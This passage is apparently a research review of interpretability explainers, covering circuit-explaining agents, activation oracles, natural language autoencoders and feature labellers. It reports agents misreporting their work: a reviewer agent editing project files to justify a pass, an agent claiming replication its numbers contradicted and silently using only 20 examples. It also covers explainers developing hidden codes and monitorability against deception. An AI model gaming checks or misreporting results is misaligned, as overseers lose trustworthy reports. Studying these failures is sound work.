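Memory is much less of a problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). The study uses 84 small transformers trained to run short, known programs. One program gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a produces 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. The researchers could work out from the programs what each of the 163 components does.

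Their agent, HyVE, writes code to observe a component, states a hypothesis about it, and tests the hypothesis by changing the component's activations. It tries up to three hypotheses per component. To measure what the tests contribute, Khan and colleagues also ran a version that skipped the tests and kept the first hypothesis. Task accuracy in the table is the share of circuits whose overall task the agent described correctly. Description quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the agent's descriptions of single components.

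| Underlying model | Task accuracy, no tests | Task accuracy, with tests | Description quality, no tests | Description quality, with tests | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 63% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 75% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 83% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 62% |

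Testing helped Claude and Gemini noticeably but made little difference to the other two models. The gains of 10 and 14 points amount to about eight and twelve circuits, so their exact size is uncertain, but all four models improved.

The gains seem to be small because the agents test their hypotheses poorly. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the hypotheses of the three proprietary models nearly always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed, often because of basic errors such as mismatched array shapes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans scored only 1.24. One incomplete plan was meant to test the hypothesis that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. The experiment would have shown whether the layer mattered, but not whether it combined that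 information.

An agent can also get the right answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, running on the same Claude model. Claude Code matched HyVE's task accuracy of 77% but changed the network's activations in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network.

The consequences were more serious in a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues applied HyVE to ten components that earlier research had linked to adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Some of these components look important through the logit lens but have little effect on the answer when researchers change them. HyVE described eight correctly with Claude, six with GPT-5.4 and only one with Gemini, which often treated logit-lens signals as proof of a causal role. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small circuits,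 so the ranking on those circuits predicted performance on a real model poorly.

### Do agents use their results?

Newer models still sometimes misread their own experiments. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represented each of 20 concepts. For "Portuguese", Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that had activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). For "cat", the same model correctly rejected a feature that activated more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about cats.

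More testing did not reliably help, either. Opus 5 tried about 80 candidate features per concept and Claude Sonnet 5 about 14, yet their overall scores were 65.4 and 65.0. The best agents' features were close to those chosen by experts at separating texts about the concept from other texts (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100), but scored far lower when Tan and colleagues used them to steer the model (31.5 against 57.8). Part of the steering gap is unsurprising, because the agents' tool reported only activations, so they could not test steering before choosing.

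The problem also occurs outside interpretability. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs by research agents in eight domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

One remedy is to check the research process as well as the conclusion. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews interpretability projects by rerunning their code. It compares the plan, the code and the report, tries to replicate the results, and tests whether the findings carry over to new data or models. The researchers used it to review 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by people.

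In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the name circuit and reported that its results strongly supported the published account. But the circuit it tested retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so on its own it slightly favoured the wrong one. A judge comparing only the conclusion with the literature would have given this project full marks. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered. In another project, the agent calculated its main result from only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the full data gave 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66.

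The reviewing agent's verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run code. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 others. The experts were three of the study's own authors, with only one assigned to each project, so the comparison is not fully independent. In early runs, the reviewer sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until the researchers restricted its access. This kind of review catches unsupported conclusions, but an explanation can still be wrong even when all the code runs and the numbers replicate.

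### Why agents that explain features report gains

Results for agents that explain sparse autoencoder features seem to contradict the results on circuits. *SAGE* reports clear improvements over one-pass labels, as do Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, though both papers' metrics partly favour the revised descriptions.

The difference probably comes from the baselines. One-pass feature labels rely only on top-activating texts, whereas the single pass in the circuit study had experimental results. If agents gain mainly from more varied evidence, they should beat the first baseline and tie with the second, which is roughly what happened. The results of Schwettmann and colleagues partly fit this explanation, since adding experiments to a good fixed set of inputs helped with factual relations but not with hidden concepts.

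The tasks also differ. A feature can respond to almost anything, so its first label is often too broad, and one well-chosen test can reveal the error, as testing "don't" did for SAGE's "can't" feature. A head in a known circuit has only a few plausible roles, and the prompts all follow one template, so ten prompts may show most of what it does.

The scoring methods widen the gap. SAGE's largest gains are on the measure closest to its own tests, which favors the agent. Matching descriptions to a short list of published roles has the opposite bias, because it can miss improvements. If only one role on the list involved contractions, "negative contractions" and "can't" would get the same score, and the agent would get no credit for its correction.

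Differences in model strength explain less, because SAGE and the circuit study each used one model for both the agent and the baseline. A stronger model could make experiments redundant by guessing better from the start, or more useful by designing and interpreting them better. Khan and colleagues' results suggest the second, since the tests helped most with two of the models whose code usually worked, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

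The agents also use far more computation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's loop makes 13 language model calls per feature and costs 34 times as much as producing a single label, though still under one cent with GPT-4o-mini. A fairer baseline would be a single-pass method with the same budget, for example one that writes a dozen labels and keeps the one that best predicts activations on fresh examples.

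### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies separates the value of having experimental results from the value of choosing the experiments. A decisive study would use the same model and total computation in every condition and vary only the evidence.

| Condition | What the explainer receives |
|---|---|
| Guess | The task and the type of component, but no measurements |
| Examples | The usual examples, in one pass |
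| Standard tests | The examples, plus results from a fixed set of near misses and interventions, in one pass |
| Borrowed tests | The examples, plus every result that an agent obtained on the same component, in one pass |
| Agent | The examples, plus the freedom to design its own tests |

The guess condition would measure memory and informed guessing. Comparing standard tests with examples alone would show whether experimental evidence helps. Comparing the borrowed condition, in which a single pass receives the agent's results, with standard tests would show whether an agent picks more useful experiments than a fixed procedure. If the agent then did better than the single pass that received its results, the gain would have to come from forming and revising hypotheses along the way.

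The components should have known but unpublished functions, as in Khan and colleagues' small transformers, and some should have a rare second function that the usual examples miss. Another team should write the test inputs and interventions without seeing any of the descriptions. The study would also have to be larger than existing ones. If two conditions gave different results on a fifth of the components, the study would need about 600 components to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

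If standard tests did as well as the agent, researchers could run the same set of tests on every component and drop the loop. If the agent did better mainly on components with a rare second function, it would make sense to use it only where a standard description predicts activations poorly.

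## Do trained explainers read activations or guess from the text?

Trained explainers are language models, so they are good at guessing. Much of the evidence for them does not rule out text inversion, in which an explainer recovers words from the activations and answers from those words, often adding information from its training.

Suppose the subject model reads "After landing in Japan, she went to change some money", and an explainer has to name the currency represented in the model's activations. The explainer could recover only the word "Japan" from the activations and use its own knowledge to answer "yen", even if the subject model had learned nothing about the yen.

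*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information you can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. If the input contains the word "Japan", that word isn't privileged, because anyone can read it there.

### The same scores without activations

Li and colleagues repeated the LatentQA test with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They added a comparison in which an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the original text and the question, but no activations.

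They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave ordinary Llama only the rebuilt text, which was sometimes wrong.

| Method | Country's currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
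| Llama with the original text | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama with the rebuilt text | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

On average, the decoder did no better than a model that only read the text. It did significantly better on the two athlete tasks, but the scoring may explain this. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and ordinary Llama tends to be wordier than a decoder trained to answer briefly.

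The last row shows that the activations contain enough of the text to answer these questions by text inversion. We can't tell from this test whether the decoder recovers the words this way or reads the facts directly.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

To test whether a decoder reads activations or guesses from the text, Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on biographies of invented people but did not train the decoder on them. When people's names suggested their countries, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up facts, it was zero.

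On the shuffled version, the decoder's answers matched the original facts better than they matched the facts the subject model had learned, so the decoder was mostly guessing from the names.

The researchers also reversed the test by teaching the decoder about the made-up people and having it explain a Llama model that had never encountered them. The Llama model knew none of the answers, so the decoder couldn't have read them from its activations, and a faithful explainer should have got nothing right. The decoder was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses account for part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

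The decoders in these results had 8 billion parameters and were trained only on LatentQA's data. Activation oracles, which had broader training, did somewhat better on the similar test by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier.

Li and colleagues trained a decoder based on a different model, Ministral, to read Llama's activations. It scored no higher than 20% on any of the six original tasks, so using a different model as the explainer may not be a good way to keep the two models' knowledge apart.

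### Activation oracles on safety tasks

In March 2026, outside researchers tested the released activation oracles on questions a safety auditor might ask, mostly about the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. Many answers were too vague to be wrong. A judge model classed 49% of 77 answers about Qwen3-32B's reasoning as vague or generic.

Other answers were specific but false. When the model had to do arithmetic without writing out its steps, the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12, even when the answer was −8,369. In another case, an oracle confused a problem about ice cubes with one about hen houses. Failures like these led to the number-prediction and topic tests in Bauer and colleagues' later work.

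One experiment controlled for text inversion by using neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the model had written both for complete problems and for problems with a missing fact. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

Another experiment tested the oracle on topics that Chinese models tend to censor. The oracle's answers revealed some of the censored facts, but they sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. The oracle had started as a copy of the model whose activations it read, so its weights already contained these facts, and its training had apparently made it more likely to state them.

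Text inversion does not easily explain some of the oracles' successes. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing. This agrees with the Taboo and injected-concept tests described earlier, in which the answer was also missing from the text. Trained explainers can evidently extract information from activations that isn't in the text, but it is harder to tell when they have done so.

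### Better questions and a broader benchmark

Bauer and colleagues, including Karvonen, blame much of this on the training data. The questions in LatentQA are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, and an explainer that has to answer them anyway learns to guess or be vague. The researchers propose using training questions that can be answered from the activations but are hard to answer from the nearby text.

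To get such questions, they have Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject model's written reasoning at some point and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from the model's activations on it. For example, if the first part ends just before the model notices a mistake, the question might be what the model is about to reconsider. The oracle receives activations from the first part only.

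This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sonnet has to guess what the activations contain, and the oracle is a copy of the subject model, so it might work out the next step by itself.

The team also released AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles that tries to limit text inversion. Some tests check whether the oracle can detect flattery, predict a change of mind or find a secret word. Others measure vagueness and false details. The most direct control for text inversion uses the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers change. An oracle can't pass this test by reading the tokens alone, but it can still pass by recovering earlier words that attention has carried into those tokens.

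Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding the other changes raised it to 0.435. The main ones were using activations from five layers instead of one, text written by the subject model, and a stronger injected signal. A combined score for avoiding false details rose from 69% to 85%, and the specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but say the new oracles are much easier to use.

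They also argue that some earlier tests were unfair because oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test of flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its probability for "Yes" was usually higher when the correct answer was yes, which gave an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance). The bias toward "No" doesn't explain every poor result, since the outside researchers had also used AUC for flattery and got only 0.60.

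Oracles also do better with more activations. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. With about twenty, it matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and with fifty it scored higher.

Asking the same question several times is a simple way to catch guesses. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Compared with accepting every single answer, this filter would remove nearly all the wrong answers, but also about 60% of the right ones. Agreement is less useful when an explainer has a consistent bias, such as always answering 10 or 12.

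The most worrying result, reported in a footnote, is that a model trained on the same task but given the preceding text instead of activations performed about as well as the oracle. The team ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and is unsure of the result, so they do not consider it strong evidence. If it held up on every task, an oracle could still help locate where a model stores information, but it would be no better at monitoring a model than one trained to do the task from the text alone.

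### False claims in natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question, so it has less to guess from. It still makes many false claims about the text the subject model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors in their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to split each explanation into claims and check every claim against the text.

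General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean history, an explanation might correctly identify the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but wrongly claim that the passage mentions a particular chronicle. Most false claims were related to the text.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. When they read explanations, they look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

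They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Two studies found no drop in false claims with longer training, even though training should reduce them if true claims help more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that unsupported details increased during training for NLAs based on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The two studies used different models and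 scoring, so their results don't directly conflict.

Chen suggests that using a single reconstructed activation is part of the problem. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the usual reward is the same. But if the real activation is 0, only the second explanation fits. Chen's method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations compatible with an explanation. It kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

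Bazzani and Mossing reward true claims using a judge that checks them against the text. This can correct a mistake in the name of a chronicle, but not a false claim about what the model intends. Rewarding accuracy about the text could even encourage text inversion.

### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could also develop a private code. For instance, the position of a bullet point or an odd choice of synonym might carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the effect did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences lowered it more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

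*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* finds much the same for the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When another model rewrote an explanation without changing its meaning, the reconstruction typically moved by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the explanation's words moved it by 15.2%. About one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, for no reason visible in the text. The rewriting model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some tendencies with the NLA.

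Codes did appear in a much smaller experiment. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained NLAs on short synthetic texts generated from a template, so the true content of every activation was known. All five standard runs developed codes in which a false statement carried real information. For example, an NLA might write "lamp" whenever the text contained a mirror. The reconstructor would learn to decode "lamp" correctly, but a person would be misled. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded statements but still relied on the true ones.

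Paraphrasing might not expose a code like this, since a French translation would still mention a lamp. The tests on released NLAs are therefore good evidence against codes that depend on wording, but weaker evidence against codes made of false claims. A separately trained reconstructor is a better test for the second kind.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Even without a code, a good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is true. Slava Chalnev's explanations were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but choosing one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, or ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts. A few correct themes can supply that much information even if many of the details around them are false.

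The same explanations were less useful for answering specific questions. A linear probe correctly classified texts as positive or negative 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model reading the explanations. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe always recovered the first digit from the activation, but only 52% of the explanations contained it. This was an early system with a small subject model, and the probes had the advantage of being trained on the exact question. Still, the results show that an explanation can be good enough to identify an activation and omit information the activation contains.

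Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general argument. They imagine an explanation with two parts: a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation, so the reconstructor may not need the second, which is a claim about what the state does. Replacing the second part with a false claim that affected the reconstruction just as little would leave the score unchanged.

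They argue that the deletion experiment did not test any claim about the model's processing, because all the deleted claims were about the text. Related false claims also helped the score more than unrelated ones did. This suggests that the score rewards closeness to the topic, since a measure of truth should not favor a false claim just because it is close.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests the argument directly. For 40 real conversations, it compares the NLA's explanation with competing texts by running each through the NLA's own reconstructor. The text that gives a reconstruction closer to the real activation scores higher.

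The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. It won 60.2% of comparisons against copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and the 95% confidence interval of 47–73% includes chance. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim.

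The 60% may be too low. The paper assumes that the original explanation is true, but NLAs often make false claims. If half of the changed claims had been false to begin with, the judge would have been right about half the time on those and about 70% of the time on the others. Even 70% would be poor for claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. The result also comes from only 35 conversations and one NLA.

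Dingeto found something similar in 1,517 specific claims by the same kind of NLA. Reversing a claim made the reconstruction noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases, although overall reconstruction was good. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims just as often, the true figure would be about 7%. Probes also recovered general topics from the activations much better than specific facts. The explainer's details may often be false because the activation doesn't contain the correct ones.

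### What editing an explanation can show

The best evidence that trained explainers read activations comes from experiments that change the model's behaviour. In the reward experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation produced a steering direction that made Claude Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers. An explainer that only guessed from the text would have no obvious way to produce a direction with this effect.

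Other methods also support some NLA explanations, including those in the two investigations of Opus 4.6 described earlier. The explanations generally agreed well with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active on the same activation, although NLA claims were often more specific than any feature. This agreement is good evidence that a theme is present in the activation, but not that the NLA correctly describes how the model uses it.

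Šekrst and Geld accept the results of the edits but not the conclusion that reconstruction is a good test of truth. The edits show that "reward" and "penalty" correspond to different regions of activation space, and that moving between them affects the model's choice. The state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and all three might respond to the edits in the same way. The evidence also came from steering the model and observing its behavior, not from the reconstruction score.

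The two sides partly agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree that NLAs make such checks easier, because the reconstructor can turn an edited claim into a steering direction. They propose that reports separate claims that identify a state from claims about its function, and mark claims about function as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention. They also suggest publishing the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of how often the uncheckable claims are false.

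The remaining disagreement matters most for hidden goals and deliberate deception, where auditors would most like to rely on the explainer but its explanations are hardest to check. A researcher can check an explanation of a rhyme by changing the rhyme. If an explanation suggests that a model has a hidden goal, steering may show that some state affects the model's behaviour, but there may be no independent record of the goal to compare the explanation with.

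### Making the subject model easier to read

As a remedy, Dingeto proposes changing the subject model instead of the explainer, after attempts to improve the explainer alone failed. When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction, it raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences without making more such claims.

The new method, RECAP, chooses some content in advance and trains the subject model to keep that content readable. It adds small linear classifiers that have to recover the content from the model's activations, and trains everything on a combined loss:

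L = L_LM + w · L_read

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_read is the classifiers' error, and w sets how much readability counts. The classifiers might adapt to the model in ways that no other reader could use, so Dingeto measured success with new probes trained afterwards.

On the synthetic texts, the codes disappeared and new NLAs stated the chosen content almost perfectly. Dingeto then tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, using 64 chosen words. Probes detected whether these words had occurred in the recent text with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without RECAP, and the increase in next-token loss was indistinguishable from zero. A new NLA improved less. 44–46% of the context words it stated were correct, compared with almost none for the ordinary model.

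Dingeto also tested the probes on deliberate lies by simulating an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with the false word that gives the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a lie would normally cause, so an auditor who relied on the score to detect lies could easily be fooled. Probes on the RECAP model still separated the lies from true claims with an AUC of 0.95, while probes on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

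But RECAP loses much of the advantage of trained explainers, because developers have to decide in advance what should be readable, and an NLA is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. If the content is known and labelled, a probe can report it without an explainer. RECAP's benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless developers keep the classifiers in place.

RECAP also does little about text inversion. The content chosen for Pythia-160M was words from the preceding text, so the training made it easier to recover what the model had read. Changing the activations that held this content barely affected the model's behaviour, so the model did not necessarily use the content just because it was readable. Applying the method to plans or intentions would require reliable labels for them during training, and no one yet knows how to get these.

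## Trained and hand-designed explainers on the same features

Trained and hand-designed explainers are easier to compare on neurons and SAE features than on single activations, because researchers can run new text through the subject model and check whether the unit activates as described, whichever explainer wrote the description. Several teams have scored both kinds of explainer this way, but the hand-designed explainer has nearly always been a one-pass labeller rather than an agent that runs experiments.

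### Training a better labeller

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steinhardt later summarised this Transluce project as a small trained model outperforming GPT-4. The paper actually compares the trained model with GPT-4o-mini, which is less capable than GPT-4, so the result is weaker evidence that training can make up for size.

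The explainer reads 10 to 20 of the text excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a description. It does not receive activation vectors. A single attempt often fails to produce a good description. Five descriptions of the same neuron had simulation scores ranging from 0.01 to 0.86. The lowest-scoring one was about technical terms and official documents, and the highest-scoring one was a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB".

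The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The original model needed about 150 descriptions to match the best of 50 from the fine-tuned model. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the fine-tuned model's best descriptions brought a further, much smaller gain. Much of the benefit of training was therefore that it reduced the number of attempts needed to get a good description.

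On 100 neurons, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had an average score of 0.61, and a human expert had 0.55. The expert, one of the paper's authors, could see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron to the model's 25. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions much like the model's. With an untrained simulator, the model's score fell to 0.38 and the expert's to 0.34, but the model was still significantly ahead.

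### Labelling a feature from its direction

An explainer can also work without excerpts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested for privileged information) inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's prompt in place of a word and trained the explainer to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. The features came from Llama-3.1-8B, and the team held out 1,550 of them for testing.

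The table gives simulation scores, multiplied by 100. The last two columns show the explainers' scores on vectors unlike those in training: whole activations, and differences between activations on two similar sentences.

| Source of the description | SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
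| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| The feature's own Neuronpedia label | 43.3 | – | – |

The trained Llama did much better than a method that copied the label of the most similar feature, so it had learned more than how to look up labels. It also scored slightly higher than the Neuronpedia labels, the kind it had learned from, even though the simulator had trained on Neuronpedia labels too and should, if anything, have favoured them.

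A manual check suggests why the labels could do worse than the explainer's descriptions. The researchers examined 100 features where a judge model had found no similarity between the description and the label. In about 43% of cases the label was wrong or too vague, and in about 27% the explainer had made a clear mistake. The remaining cases were errors by the judge or features that are too rarely active to describe reliably. One feature with a poor label responds to phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentioned computational and algorithmic processes, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

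### Does a model explain itself best?

Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own internals, so a model trained to explain itself should do better than a different model trained to explain it. Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-8B in every column. It also learned from fewer labels. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, it reached 80% of its final score on SAE features, while Qwen3-8B reached 24%.

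However, Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B and very similar activations, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. Training a linear map to translate the smaller model's activations into those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. A model's advantage in explaining itself therefore seems to come mainly from a shared activation format, not from any special insight into itself. Shared format doesn't explain every result, since Gemma-2-9B's instruction-tuned version matched the labels for Gemma-2-9B better than Gemma-2-9B did (57% against 43%).

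In the first of the paper's two further tasks, researchers replace part of the model's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change and what the model will then say. Qwen3-8B was right about itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 54.1% of the time.

But a version of Qwen trained without the inserted activation still got 59.9% when predicting Qwen, which was better than Llama did with the activation. The same was true with the roles reversed. Most of Qwen's advantage must have come from something other than the activation, probably a copy's tendency to answer questions the way the original does.

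The second task uses no activations. The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Before training, it was right only 8.9% of the time. Here too, a copy of the target may succeed by working out how it would answer the question without the hint. This is a useful way to predict a model, but it does not require reading the model's internal states.

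### How a student can beat its teacher

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, got a larger improvement over the training labels with far less training. They left the language model unchanged and trained only an adapter that prepares a feature's direction h for insertion into the prompt:

f(h) = α · h + b

Here α is a single number and b is a vector, which makes 4,097 trainable numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Given a prompt about the meaning of the inserted "word", the model completes the answer. A slightly larger version adds a low-rank matrix, like the adapters in a predictive concept decoder.

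The table shows results for unseen features of Llama-3.3-70B. To measure the hit rate, the model writes short conversations that fit the description, and a conversation counts as a hit if the feature is active anywhere in it. The last column is the F1 score on the detection test.

| Source of the description | Hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter with low-rank matrix | 69.7% | 0.747 |
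| Adapter with α and b only | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Original label, repeated six times | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| No training | 48.1% | 0.538 |

For each feature, the researchers kept the best-scoring of each method's six descriptions and scored it again on fresh text. The second score matters because the best of six scores can be high by luck alone. For example, if a label with a true hit rate of 50% is tested six times on ten conversations each, its best result will be about 70% on average.

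The fairest comparison is between the adapter's descriptions and paraphrases of the original label. Having six wordings to choose from raised the label's hit rate from 50.0% to 60.4%, about half of the adapter's total advantage. The remaining nine percentage points are better evidence that the adapter's descriptions contained something the labels lacked.

A student can learn to be more accurate than its teacher, just as a line fitted to noisy measurements can be more accurate than the measurements themselves. Suppose the true values lie on a straight line and each of 100 measurements is off by about 10 at random. Near the middle of the data, the fitted line will be off by only about 10 / √100 = 1, because the errors largely cancel out.

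Labels written by a language model also contain many unrelated mistakes. The adapter has too few parameters to memorise these mistakes, so it has to learn what thousands of pairs of directions and labels have in common. The language model can already describe the concepts. One unseen feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and that label had a hit rate of 2%. The adapter's description of the feature, about event listeners and callback functions, had a hit rate of 100%.

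A trained explainer with more parameters can learn to reproduce the errors in its training labels. When Pepper and colleagues replaced α with a full matrix of 16.8 million numbers for the smaller Llama, the adapter's loss was 0.64 on its training labels but 1.74 on new ones. The small adapter had almost no such gap. Changing the language model's own weights, as activation oracles do, raised the hit rate on one set of features from 59.2% to only 62.3%.

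This kind of learning can correct random mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the labels share. If thousands of labels leave out a feature's weaker patterns, as "four-digit years" left out "Korean", the student will learn to leave them out too.

Training an explainer on the feature's activations instead of labels could avoid some shared mistakes. *SAEExplainer* takes this approach, and in one example it replaces a Neuronpedia label about web development with a description of the programming language Dart. Texts written from the old label did not activate the feature at all, while texts written from the new description activated it strongly. But a description can pass this test by naming only the feature's strongest pattern.

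The adapter's advantage also depends on the model and the test. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it only tied with the original labels on detection, and on Gemma-2-9B its hit rate was nearly the same as the paraphrases' (38.9% and 39.1%). The subject model also writes the test conversations, so labels in its own wording may work better for it than for another reader.

The scores in the table's two columns often come from different descriptions of the same feature. For one feature, a broad description about the history of software had a detection F1 of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero, while a narrow one about Windows release dates had an F1 of zero and a hit rate of 100%. A user who needs one description for both purposes would get a worse result than the table shows.

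### One explainer for several models

If a model explains its own activations better than other models do mainly because of their format, one explainer should work for several subject models when their activations are converted well. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests this with a shared decoder, usually Qwen3-4B, and a separate adapter for each subject model and layer. The adapter turns one activation into several vectors that the decoder processes like words. The adapter first learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can reproduce the text before the activation. The adapter and decoder then train together on 950,000 questions and answers.

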